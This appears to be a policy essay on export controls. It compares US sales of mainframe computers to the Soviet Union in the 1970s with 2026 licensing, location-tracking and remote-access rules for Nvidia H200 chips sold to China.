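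Bucy opposed selling the Cyber 76, although his argument seems to imply that finished computers are fairly safe to sell. His report claimed that the mere presence of large computers trains programmers and technicians and accustoms a society to managing complex systems. He told the Senate in 1977 that the sale would help the Soviets close the technological gap. Daniels sees a tension here. The report also said that even factory equipment does not transfer much design knowledge, so it is hard to see why a weather computer would. Soviet staff would have learned from using the Cyber 76, but they were also learning from the smaller computers that Washington approved. The machine's power was a better reason to refuse the sale.

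NSDM 247 had already restricted manufacturing know-how two years before the report, but Bucy gave the idea a theory and much more influence. The Pentagon adopted his recommendations in August 1977, and Congress included some of them in the Export Administration Act of 1979. According to Phenomenal World, the act gave more weight to a technology's potential strategic uses and less to its declared use or whether the buyer could get it elsewhere. Control Data then faced closer scrutiny even when it wanted to transfer the technology for low-capacity disk drives.

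### The Tass computer

The last major refusal had a different purpose. Tass, the official Soviet news agency, had chosen Sperry Univac to supply a message-switching system. Tass and foreign news agencies were to use it to route news reports between Moscow and the rest of the world during the 1980 Olympic Games.

American officials had worried for years about selling such a system. *Sperry Univac Computers Might Carry News of Moscow Olympics* (Allen, 1978) reported fears at the Pentagon and the CIA that the Soviets could adapt it for military command and control, or use the experience of running it to improve their military communications. Even so, according to a trade journal, the government would probably approve the sale with suitable safeguards. CoCom would then normally approve it too.

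About a week after Allen's article appeared, Carter cancelled the sale in response to the trials of the Soviet dissidents Anatoly Shcharansky and Alexander Ginzburg. He told about twenty members of Congress of the decision at the White House, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency. Time valued the order at $6.8 million, while Allen had estimated about $20 million. Carter also required a licence for all exports of oil technology to the Soviet Union.

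Carter's advisers disagreed about whether the ban would work. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, and his allies thought Washington could use the Soviets' dependence on American technology to win political concessions. Juanita Kreps, the commerce secretary, expected the ban to hurt American business without improving human rights. One senior official asked whether the Russians were really going to free dissidents "over a computer that they could buy from the French". Senator Frank Church supported Carter's decision but noted that such direct reprisals had not worked before. Senator Henry Jackson wanted Carter to go further and block a $144 million plant for making oil-drilling equipment.

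The security concerns about the Tass system were real, but Sperry might well have received its licence if the Soviet courts had acquitted the two dissidents. The cancellation is therefore better evidence about the use of trade as punishment than about the military danger of selling computers.

Sales of large American computers to the Soviet Union ended in stages by the close of the 1970s and resumed as the Cold War was ending. In August 1990 the Commerce Department allowed Control Data to ship six mainframes worth $32 million, the most powerful computers the West had ever sent to the Soviet Union (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets*, 1990). Soviet engineers were to use them to analyse the safety of civilian nuclear reactors.

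## Whether a sold computer can be kept to civilian work

American officials approved the Kama River and Aeroflot computers because they expected safeguards to keep the machines to civilian work. IBM's proposed reservation system for the travel agency Intourist led them to examine that expectation more closely. In October 1974 the Export Administration Review Board asked the Pentagon to assemble experts from five agencies, including the Atomic Energy Commission and NASA. Their study went to the commerce secretary in July 1975 with a covering letter, *Letter to Honorable Rogers C. B. Morton from Robert Ellsworth* (1975).

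### The Intourist study

IBM offered two linked computers. One would answer booking clerks' queries immediately, while the other would produce reports and serve as a backup. Intourist wanted the system to handle 11 million travellers by 1978 and keep track of rooms in 500 hotels. No American company had proposed a larger installation for a communist country.

The experts worried most about spare capacity. A booking computer has to be fast enough for the busiest hours, which leaves much of its power unused the rest of the time. The standby machine had even more time to spare. Unlike Aeroflot's system, Intourist's could split into two working computers, each with its own disk drives. Staff could run secret work on the standby machine while the other took bookings, and an outside observer would have very little chance of noticing. The processors were also interchangeable, so for at least half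 the time the weaker one could handle the bookings and leave the stronger one free for scientific calculations.

The experts looked for a way to make the processors useless for weapons design, which needs floating-point arithmetic to handle very large and very small numbers. The booking system did not need it, and IBM estimated that disabling it would cost about $50,000. But IBM wrote its regular software updates on the assumption that every machine in the series had it, and Soviet engineers could have restored it fairly easily. Slowing the arithmetic down would have required rewriting software, at a cost of about $3 million. The experts concluded that no feasible change to the processors would work as a safeguard.

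The experts had more success with the disk drives. IBM had offered 48 drives, which were two generations ahead of any known Soviet model and easy to carry to another computer. The system could start with 24, so the experts recommended that number, with more to follow if Intourist showed a need. They also wanted IBM to train only as many Soviet staff as the installation required, including no more than six system programmers.

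Nothing could stop the KGB from also using the booking system for surveillance. Since 1961 it had received a daily machine-made list of the previous day's tourist arrivals, and its officers received daily reports from Intourist's guides. A computer with every traveller's itinerary would make this surveillance much easier. Bookings and surveillance would use the same records, so no one could tell them apart by checking a log of computer time.

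The experts proposed several safeguards against military use. IBM employees would work at the site for at least three years, and for longer if Intourist's own business still took up less than 75 per cent of the computers' time. A monthly report to the US embassy would account for each processor's hours. If Washington suspected a serious diversion and got no satisfactory explanation, it could order IBM to withdraw its staff and stop all support. After the first year, the spare parts on site would last four months at most.

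The experts thought that these measures could be "reasonably effective" in deterring and detecting military use that took up significant computer time. They had little experience to go on, since Washington had accepted similar terms for Kama River and Aeroflot only months earlier. They also warned that safeguards reduce the risk at each site without removing it, so the total risk grows with the number of sites. They therefore advised keeping such installations few and small. If the chance of an undetected diversion were 5 per cent at each site, for example, the chance of at least one among 20 sites would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

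The experts took no position on the sale, which they considered a policy question outside their competence. But Ellsworth, an assistant secretary of defense, told the commerce secretary that the Pentagon had "serious doubts" about approving it. He wrote that the Intourist system was easier to divert than the other two, that the KGB's use of it was "both likely and unpreventable", and that approval would set a precedent for selling the Soviets other very large computers built around databases. The review board refused the sale that September.

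### Where, who and what for

An official who wants to keep an H200 to civilian work must find out where the chip is, who is using it, and what people later do with the models it helps to train. For the Intourist computers, the experts could partly answer the first two questions by counting disk drives and checking how staff used computer time. They had no safeguard against use by the KGB, because the KGB wanted the system's legitimate product, an up-to-date record of travellers.

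The table shows what the main measures of 2026 can establish.

| Measure | Where is the chip? | Who is using it? | What do people do with the finished model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test before export | No | No | No |
| Exporter's certificates and customer checks | Declared site only | Customers who identify themselves honestly | A promise, from cloud companies and their customers only |
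| Fleet Intelligence | Roughly, where the operator installs it | No | No |
| Location verification required by law | Roughly, or exactly with an inspection | No | No |
| Remote-access rule | No | The owners of large cloud customers | No |

### The conditions on H200 licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the terms for selling the H200. Some of them protect American customers. For example, the computing power exported to China for each type of chip may not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received.

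The conditions on use are mostly promises. The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users, or for work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. BIS commits to routinely checking the certificates by "any methods it deems appropriate", but the rule does not describe those methods. The rule also does not require anything like IBM's resident engineers or monthly accounts of computer time. Individual licences may contain stricter terms, which BIS normally keeps confidential.

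An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the country. The test can catch a chip that is faster than the licence allows, but it can't show what happens to the chips after delivery.

Customer checks give some control over how the chips are used after the sale, because the Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who rents them. Screening can find a PLA institute that applies under its own name or a company on the Entity List. It is much weaker against a customer with false papers, and it does not show what an approved customer computes. The buyer does the screening and reports the results through the American exporter, but a Chinese cloud company may have little desire or freedom to turn away its own country's armed forces. Intourist, the Soviet state travel agency, would also have signed a promise of civilian use, although several of its deputy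 directors over the years had been KGB officers or agents.

The rule's more lenient review applies only to users inside China and Macau. BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence for Chinese companies' sites in other countries. Yet Beijing reportedly wants buyers to keep most of their allowance of American chips outside the mainland. A Chinese company that followed Beijing's instructions could therefore break the terms of its American licence, unless BIS had separately approved the foreign site, but a reliable location check would detect the breach.

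### Finding a chip's location

Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, began as a maintenance tool. A data-centre operator installs a small program that sends Nvidia readings of each chip's temperature, power use, workload and errors. Nvidia says the program cannot change how the chip runs, and has published its source code.

The software can also estimate location from the time a message takes to travel between a chip and one of Nvidia's servers. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which sets a limit on the distance:

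maximum distance in kilometres = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 4 milliseconds of contacting it, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. It cannot be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 45 milliseconds. A slow reply is harder to interpret because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. PC Guide, citing Reuters, likens the method's accuracy to that of locating a computer by its internet address. Wccftech says the method identifies the country where the chip is operating.

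Checking a chip's location is useful against smuggling. If a chip that its owner has declared in Malaysia responds from China, that suggests it was smuggled, and if it stops responding, inspectors have a reason to visit. Location checks are much less useful for H200s that Nvidia has sold to China under licence, because those chips are supposed to be there. An estimate accurate to the nearest country, or even city, cannot distinguish an internet company's data centre from a military laboratory a few streets away.

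The H200 also lacks one of the software's stronger features. Newer chips can sign a description of their own settings with a built-in digital certificate, which lets Nvidia confirm that the chip is genuine and its configuration is unaltered. Fleet Intelligence supports this for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not for Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200. The timing method does not need a newer chip. Developers have demonstrated it on H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary that supports location checks.

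Until recently, customers could choose whether to install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. That term would not normally include Tencent or ByteDance. The software covered just over 100,000 chips at the time, less than 2 per cent of the number that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make this year. Nvidia also inspects some customers' sites after delivery.

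The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed several acceptable methods, including timing checks through a trusted server and regular inspections at the buyer's site. An American company that kept continuous control of its chips could also certify that none were missing. A later draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require these checks before export. The version in the December 2026 defence bill may differ from both.

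An inspector can locate a chip more precisely than software can, at least on the day of the visit. But inspectors can be shown fake equipment, as allegedly happened in the Super Micro case. Neither a visit nor a timing check identifies who is sending programs to the chip over a network.

### Chinese fears of back doors

A measure that reassures Washington about exported chips can alarm Beijing. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a back door, a hidden way for outsiders to enter or control a device. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking functions in exported chips. Chinese officials also considered the more drastic possibility of a "kill switch" that would let someone abroad turn the chips off.

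When Nvidia announced the monitoring software that December, it denied that its chips had hardware tracking, kill switches or back doors, and said customers would choose whether to install the program. Vietnam Star reported that Nvidia also told CNBC the software would not let Nvidia or anyone else disable a chip.

The published code gives this denial some support, because Chinese engineers can inspect what the program collects. But even software that cannot control a chip would show an American company where Chinese computing power is and how heavily its owners use it, which American intelligence agencies would like to know. The assurance that the program is optional also no longer holds once a law or a sales contract requires it. And the draft bill allows location checks that run in firmware, the low-level software built into a device, which outsiders usually find harder to examine than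 an open program.

Beijing therefore has a reasonable objection to tracking even if Nvidia is telling the truth about kill switches. Chinese officials raised a similar objection in 1976, when they refused unrestricted inspection of the Cyber 172. If they forbid the tracking software now, Washington will have to choose between selling the chips without it and not selling them.

Without a kill switch, Washington also has weaker sanctions against a buyer that breaks its promises. IBM could have let the Intourist system run down by withholding spare parts. But an H200 may run for years without help from Nvidia, so Washington's main threat is to block further sales.

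### Computing rented from other countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, covers chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides large amounts of computing to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

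The licence requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Operators that already serve them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. A separate licence requirement covers chip imports into five countries that BIS considers likely routes for diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). American companies that meet reporting conditions are exempt from this separate requirement.

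Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold for a large amount of computing as a combined total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. Operators must count the chips across all data centres that they link to work as one. The 70-billion-parameter training run that takes 10,000 chips 18 days would take 760 H200s about eight months, so the threshold is low enough to obstruct the training of large models.

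The threshold is too high to catch most of the military purchases and rentals in the public record. Northwestern Polytechnical University, for example, rented at least 56 accelerators in 2026. If these were all H200s in one foreign data centre with no other Chinese customers, 56 would be about 7 per cent of the threshold.

The rule makes data-centre operators investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. An honest operator with accurate records can find the Chinese parent of a company registered in Singapore. But ownership does not show what the customer is computing, and the rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems depends on that. BIS exempted these systems, which choose the products or videos a website shows, because it does not think they pose the same danger. The same chips can also train language models, so someone has to check that they are doing the exempt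 work.

The rule could still have a large effect on China's total computing power. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies were remotely using about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, slightly more than all the H200s and MI325Xs that BIS had approved by May 2026 would add. If BIS refused most licences and enforced the rule well, it could offset much of the computing power that the chip sales provide. But BIS will consider each application separately, and it has exempted an unknown share of the remote computing.

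### What people do with the finished model

Even constant, perfectly accurate location tracking of every licensed H200 would not reveal whether the PLA used a model trained on those chips. A Chinese internet company could train a model on them and publish it, and a PLA unit could then download it without any of the chips moving.

In terms of probability, a piece of evidence changes an estimate only if it is more likely in one case than in the other:

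odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the PLA uses the model ÷ probability of the evidence if it does not)

Here the two probabilities are equal, so the fraction is 1. An analyst who thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the PLA would use the model would still think so after reading a perfect record of every chip's location.

Monitoring the training itself would add little, because training a model to translate hotel reviews also makes it better at translating intercepted messages, even if the engineers have no military use in mind. As with the KGB's use of hotel bookings, the military benefit comes from a genuine civilian product.

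The January rule contains one condition on finished models. If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will pass on the parameters of models trained on the chips to users not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. The buyer and its customers must also keep military users from getting remote access to such models. Read literally, this would stop a cloud company such as Alibaba from publishing a model trained on licensed H200s, so the PLA could get the use of a published model through a broken promise even if the chips never left the buyer's data centre. A buyer with no cloud business, such as a car maker or game company, does not have to make this promise.

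The condition would be hard to enforce. A model's parameter file does not necessarily show which chips produced it, and large Chinese companies own Huawei chips and older Nvidia chips as well as new ones. The November rule also removed a separate export classification for model parameters, which the Biden administration created in January 2025 and nobody ever enforced.

Evidence of how a model is used has to come from its users. The PLA's requests for systems built on DeepSeek and Qwen show more about military use than a record of a chip's location could. But these requests usually appear after the model is public, when restrictions on the chips that trained it can no longer keep it from the PLA.

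## What the computer gap did to Soviet military power

Safeguards applied only to the computers the United States agreed to sell. The value of refusing to sell others, such as the Cyber 76, depends on how much weak computing hurt Soviet forces and how much of that weakness export controls caused.

### The size of the gap

The most detailed public estimate of the gap is the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a secret assessment that the agency released in 2010. It compared the dates on which American and Soviet manufacturers first delivered civilian products that did the same job. The CIA's analysts believed that civilian machines were a fair guide to the general-purpose computers the Soviet military used.

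| Technology | American lead in years |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor working memory | 3–5 |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 |
| Minicomputers | 4–6 |
| Large multi-user and real-time software | 5–10 |
| Mainframes | 7–8 |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 |
| High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 |
| Magnetic tape drives | 18 |

The supercomputer figure is a minimum. The Cray-1, the first American commercial model, reached a customer in 1976, and the CIA expected no Soviet equivalent before 1985.

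Comparing the dates of first deliveries understates the gap, because a Soviet factory might deliver a few machines and then struggle to make more. Companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was between a thousandth and a hundredth of that. It thought that accounting for volume and quality would add at least several years to the American lead.

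### Harm to the armed forces

The CIA believed that the Soviet Union had enough computers for high-priority military and civilian projects that needed only a few machines. The military could take what it needed even when the country was short of computers, as the priority argument holds for Chinese chips. Ordinary factories and the Soviet Union's allies had to wait, and the CIA expected the shortage to seriously hinder the modernisation of Soviet industry. That industrial delay would also have weakened the armed forces, but slowly and indirectly.

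Giving a project priority did not help if it needed a computer that nobody in the Soviet Union could build. The CIA thought the lack of such computers had probably harmed missile defence and real-time command systems, which collect battlefield reports and send out orders as events happen.

A missile-defence computer has to track every object its radar detects and work out which ones are warheads, which travel about seven kilometres per second. Suppose there are 1,000 warheads, decoys and fragments. The Cray-1 could perform up to 160 million operations per second, or 160,000 for each object. The basic version of the Soviet Elbrus-1 could perform 1.5 million, or 1,500 for each object, according to its makers' figures, which the CIA considered optimistic.

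Large command systems depended more on magnetic disks because they had to search big databases quickly. Western engineers told the CIA that slow disks would severely limit any Soviet computer faster than about five million operations per second, since the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data.

The agency could only "speculate with reasonable confidence" that the Soviet lag in computing had delayed, weakened or ruled out systems that needed very fast computers. It said it lacked the information to judge the effect on other military systems. The released text does not name any specific weapon that the lag affected.

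The harm to missile defence also mattered less than it might have, because a 1972 treaty, amended in 1974, limited each superpower to a single missile-defence site. Even with excellent computers, the Soviet Union could not have protected the whole country from one site. Better computers might have made it more practical to expand the Soviet system suddenly if the treaty had collapsed.

Soviet weapons in service were often as modern as Western ones, even though the Soviet Union was 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use technology, according to the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987). Moscow gave weapons production unusual priority. Western armed forces also often used older technology than civilian companies could buy, so they did not get the full benefit of the West's lead in computing.

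### How Soviet designers worked around weak computers

The simplest solution was to design weapons that needed less computing. Soviet designers tended to avoid the complex, multi-mission weapons that the United States often preferred, because these needed more computing. The CIA's *Dependence of Soviet Military Power on Economic Relations With the West* (1981), a joint estimate by several American intelligence agencies, concluded that Soviet designers deliberately made weapons that relied as little as possible on technologies in which the country was weak.

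In 1985 the CIA was less sure of the reason. Soviet designers had long been conservative, so perhaps they never wanted much computing power. They also knew their computers were limited and may have kept their plans modest for that reason. The agency thought both explanations were probably partly true. This makes it hard to measure how much the computer gap hurt the Soviet military, because weapons that nobody proposed don't appear in the records as delays.

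For unreliable parts, the solution was duplication. Soviet intercontinental missiles carried three computers, while the American Minuteman and MX used one for the same work. Suppose each computer has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing in flight, and the missile can continue as long as two of the three work. The chance of losing the missile is then:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 per cent

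Individual onboard computers failed in Soviet flight tests, but the CIA knew of no test that failed because of them. Using triple computers added weight and power consumption, but it was not in itself a sign of backwardness, since American engineers were adopting them for the F-16's flight controls and the Navstar navigation satellites.

Soviet institutes also built special machines for the most demanding work. The M-10, which its designer Mikhail Kartsev described in 1979, performed more than five million operations per second. Up to seven could run in lockstep, for a combined speed of perhaps 35 million operations per second. That was well below the Cray-1's peak but far above the speed of an ordinary Soviet mainframe.

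The Elbrus project was partly a reaction to American progress. According to the Computer History Museum, the CDC 7600 (also called the Cyber 76) caused serious discussion in the Soviet Union about the future of fast computers. Vsevolod Burtsev proposed the Elbrus at the institute that had designed the BESM-6, and Soviet émigrés often told the CIA that it was for missile defence. The design allowed up to ten processors, but a 1982 report described one machine with two processors and the rest with only one. The CIA suspected that the institute lacked software to divide work among more processors.

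The CIA estimated that the institute's design was produced at a rate of five to ten machines a year from 1979, about as many as Cray Research delivered. The Soviet Union could therefore build large computers for its most important users, but they were much slower than Cray's. The Elbrus-2, which was supposed to exceed 100 million operations per second, had not gone into production by September 1983.

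### The decision to copy IBM

For most other users, the Soviet Union chose to imitate an American computer, IBM's System/360. IBM had introduced it in 1964 as a family of machines of different sizes, and customers could run a program written for a small model on a larger one without changing it. This appealed to Soviet planners, who wanted factories and ministries to exchange data. The Soviet Union's own attempt at such a family, the Ural-10 series, was hard to program and poorly suited to keeping records.

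*Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) describes how the Soviet Union and its allies settled on the IBM design for the joint Ryad series. Some participants wanted a design of their own, partly out of national pride. But East Germany was already working on an IBM-compatible computer and favoured that approach, and East European users had had good experience with imported IBM machines. The greatest attraction was the existing software that a compatible computer could run, which IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of working years writing.

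Export controls could do little to stop this. IBM had thousands of customers around the world, and several communist countries had legally bought small and medium-sized System/360 computers. Their specialists could join the users' group, where IBM customers exchanged programs and advice.

The Ryad computers followed the same instructions as IBM's but had different circuits and mechanical parts, which Goodman calls "functional duplication". Engineers still had to design those parts and get factories to make them. Six of the seven models were on display in Moscow by May 1973, but the largest did not go into production until 1977.

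The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) said that copying IBM's machines saved considerable time and labour and removed much of the risk. But Goodman found that copying took about as long as IBM had needed to develop the originals, and that the copies were less reliable. The two assessments are compatible if most of the saving was in software. Soviet planners could also be fairly sure that a copied design would basically work, which they could not be with the Ural-10.

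Copying foreign computers may have left the Soviet Union permanently behind. A country that copies a whole computer has to wait until the original exists, and by the time the copy is ready, the original manufacturer has usually moved on to a newer design. The CIA warned of this lag in 1981 and added that Soviet engineers lost the understanding they would have gained from original research. Copying also gave the West a small intelligence benefit, because American analysts could evaluate a familiar design more easily.

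The dates fit the warning. The first Ryad series reached users seven to eight years after the System/360, and the second trailed IBM's next family, the System/370, by about as long, so experience with the first copy did not shorten the delay. By contrast, the BESM-6, a largely Soviet design from the 1960s, was only a few years behind the CDC 3600, an American computer with a similar processor speed. Processor speed overstates the BESM-6's overall performance, however, because it had slow memory and poor disks and printers, and Soviet institutes might not have repeated its success with a whole family of machines. Copying probably gave ordinary users better computers than they would otherwise have had, but made it harder to catch up with IBM.

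### Covert acquisition

The Soviet Union also obtained Western technology through spies, smugglers and front companies. The 1982 CIA study describes a case in which Soviet engineers were having trouble making memories for the computers of Moscow's missile-defence system. A Soviet trade organisation illegally bought embargoed equipment from a company in California and moved it through the Far East and Western Europe. The equipment quickly solved the problem, although the CIA thought Soviet engineers could probably have solved it themselves with more time and money.

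The same study found that the Soviet Union had obtained enough Western chipmaking equipment, legally and illegally, to meet all its military needs for high-quality microelectronics if it combined the machines. But the CIA acknowledged that the direct effect of trade on Soviet military power "cannot be easily quantified".

A second study, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), had better evidence. It drew on Soviet documents that a KGB officer, code-named Farewell, gave to the West in 1981. The documents described a programme run by the Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet weapons development. Ministries told the commission which foreign equipment and documents they wanted, and it assigned the requests to the intelligence services and other collectors.

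Between 1976 and 1980 the programme fully met more than 3,500 of these requests. It acquired over 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 technical documents, and Soviet designers used about half the equipment and a fifth of the documents. One request was for manuals and operating-system data for IBM's System/370, the model for the second Ryad series, and information about IBM's new projects. Soviet engineers also copied Intel's 8080A microprocessor so closely that they kept part of its name.

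A separate smuggling programme supplied production lines, acquiring more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment from the early 1970s to the early 1980s. According to the Pentagon study, this equipment was largely responsible for cutting the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985.

According to the study, virtually every Soviet military research project benefited from foreign material, more than 5,000 a year by the early 1980s. In most cases, the material raised a project's technical level or shortened a stage of research. It changed the technical approach of only about a hundred projects a year, or 2 per cent, and led to several hundred new ones. Even where research went faster, the basic time needed to bring an advanced weapon into service stayed about the same.

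The National Academies panel also urged caution, because Soviet officials had a reason to exaggerate their successes to their superiors. It accepted that the programme was massive and often effective, but found that American intelligence could rarely say with much certainty that Western dual-use technology had contributed substantially to a Soviet military development. It considered espionage against Western weapons projects a greater danger, and one that export controls could do little about.

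### How much of the lag came from export controls

The CIA's 1985 list of reasons for the lag consists almost entirely of domestic problems and does not include Western export controls. Central planning left factories short of parts when a design changed. Secrecy kept engineers from learning what others were doing, so they repeated one another's work. Managers earned little by taking risks and cared more about production quotas than quality. Officials also feared that widespread computers would weaken their control of information.

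A memory factory in Yerevan, the capital of Soviet Armenia, shows how much these problems could matter. A Japanese company sold the Soviet Union the complete plant, with extensive documentation, to make plated-wire memory, which suited military use because it resisted radiation. The plant could in theory make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5 per cent of its capacity. According to the CIA's information, the cause was the poor quality of Soviet metals, and the Japanese equipment was not at fault.

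The early lag was also partly a choice. Goodman notes that in 1951 the Soviet Union became the first country in continental Europe to build a stored-program electronic computer, but its military did not give computers high priority before the mid-1960s. The military could have had better transistor machines sooner if it had pressed for them, because knowledge of the transistor had already spread through the Western world. By 1979 the country was producing more computers than it could properly support. A research institute in Uzbekistan, for example, ran its Ryad computer for three hours a day instead of the planned fifteen because it overheated in a room without air conditioning.

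West European companies had much freer access to American technology than Soviet companies did, but most of them also struggled to compete with American computer makers, even in their own countries. The Soviet industry would therefore probably have lagged even without controls. The clearest effect of the controls was that the Soviet government often could not buy a fast American computer when it needed one, whereas West European governments usually could.

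In 1981 the CIA concluded that the controls had denied the Soviet Union very powerful computers. The Soviet Union could probably have afforded them, since ten Cyber 76s at $13 million each would have cost about 2 per cent of what it spent on imported Western machinery in 1980. The Cyber 76's processing data rate was about 55 times that of the Soviet BESM-6, so even a few could have mattered to weapons designers if the designers had been able to use them. Very large computers were easier to control than most goods because they were expensive, few companies made them and each one needed expert support.

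The Soviet Union therefore lacked such machines both because its industry could not build them and because Western governments would not sell them. Removing either cause would have given it the computers, so it makes no sense to assign a percentage to each.

Disk drives offer suggestive evidence that export controls worked. NSDM 247 let Western companies share the mechanism that turned a disk but not the recording head or the magnetic surface. In 1985 the CIA found that Soviet and Bulgarian engineers had quickly adopted some mechanical features of Western drives, but that their drives were still about ten years behind in overall performance. Effective controls would produce this pattern, but it might have appeared without any restrictions, because recording heads and magnetic surfaces are harder to make than motors.

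Export controls failed to keep chipmaking equipment out of the Soviet Union, and the Soviet lag in chips shrank by about six years while the equipment was arriving. If smuggled machines caused most of that improvement, stricter enforcement could have kept Soviet chips further behind. Domestic investment must have contributed too, and Soviet factories still made far fewer microprocessors than Western factories did. *The Impact of U.S. Export Controls on the Soviet Computer Industry*, a book chapter, therefore examines large computers, disks, chips, memory and software separately.

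The domestic explanation is also weaker for the armed forces than for the rest of the economy. In the RAND study *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, Gustafson (1981) argues that internal obstacles did more to keep technology from spreading through Soviet industry than any Western embargo could. But he sees a clear case for controls in high-priority military fields, where Soviet engineers were more skilled and better able to learn from what they obtained. Denying them a foreign machine or design was therefore more likely to matter.

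A committee that Goodman led later found that the restrictions had kept some technologies out of communist countries, according to *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology*, a 1988 press report. That finding is easier to defend than the claim that the controls caused the computer gap. The controls very probably kept the fastest computers from Soviet users and may have slowed progress in disks and chips, but they explain little of the shortage of ordinary computers.

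Any effect on weapons would also have come late, because a new weapon takes many years to develop. The 1981 intelligence estimate predicted that denying the Soviet Union Western technology would have no major effect on the quality of its weapons until the late 1980s. It put the greatest effect in the 1990s and beyond, but the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991.

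## The case for selling: dependence, revenue and a slower rival industry

Supporters of selling H200s to China think a Chinese industry cut off from Nvidia would do much better than the Soviet computer industry, which copied IBM's machines and never caught up. American companies would then lose a large market, and the PLA would not be short of computing power for long.

Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known supporter of selling. He told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that America gains when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology", and added that it should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than anyone else. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC more bluntly in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on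 AI, also favours exporting American technology on a large scale.

Some independent analysts agree. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that denying China American chips will make it better at developing its own. Kumar, an engineering professor, argues in the commentary *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (2025) that the controls have already had this effect.

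### How dependence gives a state power

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the classic theory of trade dependence in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He distinguished two ways trade affects power. A country obtains goods that strengthen its armed forces (the "supply effect"), and it gains power over a partner that would suffer if the trade stopped (the "influence effect"). His main example was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's, so Germany could have ended the trade with little harm to itself.

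When the United States sells chips to China, China gains computing power (the supply effect) and the United States gains influence (the influence effect). Leaving money aside, the sale benefits the United States only if the influence is worth more than the computing power.

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman updated the theory in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argued that global networks, including finance and communications, depend on a few hubs, and that a government with legal authority over a hub can spy on the traffic or cut off an opponent. For example, SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries banks' messages about international payments, disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under European sanctions and American pressure. Nvidia resembles such a hub because so much of the world's AI software runs on its chips.

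Dependence gives leverage only if the supply is hard to replace and the threat to cut it is believable. A rough formula for the pressure on the buyer is:

expected loss = probability of a cut-off × loss per year without the goods × years needed to replace them

Suppose Beijing sees a 20 per cent chance that Washington will stop the sales unless China makes some concession. If China would lose 10 units a year for three years without the chips, its expected loss is 6 units, and Beijing should accept any concession that involves a smaller loss. If Huawei could replace the chips within a year, the expected loss would be only 2 units.

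Chips are hard to use as a threat because they last for years. Unlike a power cut, losing a chip supplier doesn't stop a data centre from running, only from growing. CNAS (2025) makes this objection, calling chips a "one-off input". The loss still builds up over time. If a company's computing power had been doubling every year, it would have half as much as it otherwise would a year after the cut-off, and a quarter as much after two years. A chip embargo could therefore hurt a country in a long commercial race but would do little in a military crisis that lasts a few weeks.

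### Keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia's software

The "addiction" Lutnick hoped for is mostly to software. Developers write programs for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving a large program to another company's chips can take months of work. CUDA also becomes more useful as more people write for it. If Chinese developers stay with CUDA, they add to its tools, and Huawei's system has fewer users to find its faults.

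AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) argues that the White House borrowed this idea from 5G telephone networks and misunderstands how AI works. CNAS points out that developers can use American hardware today and gradually add Chinese software on top. CNAS also notes that American AI companies, including Anthropic, have already reduced their reliance on Nvidia's system.

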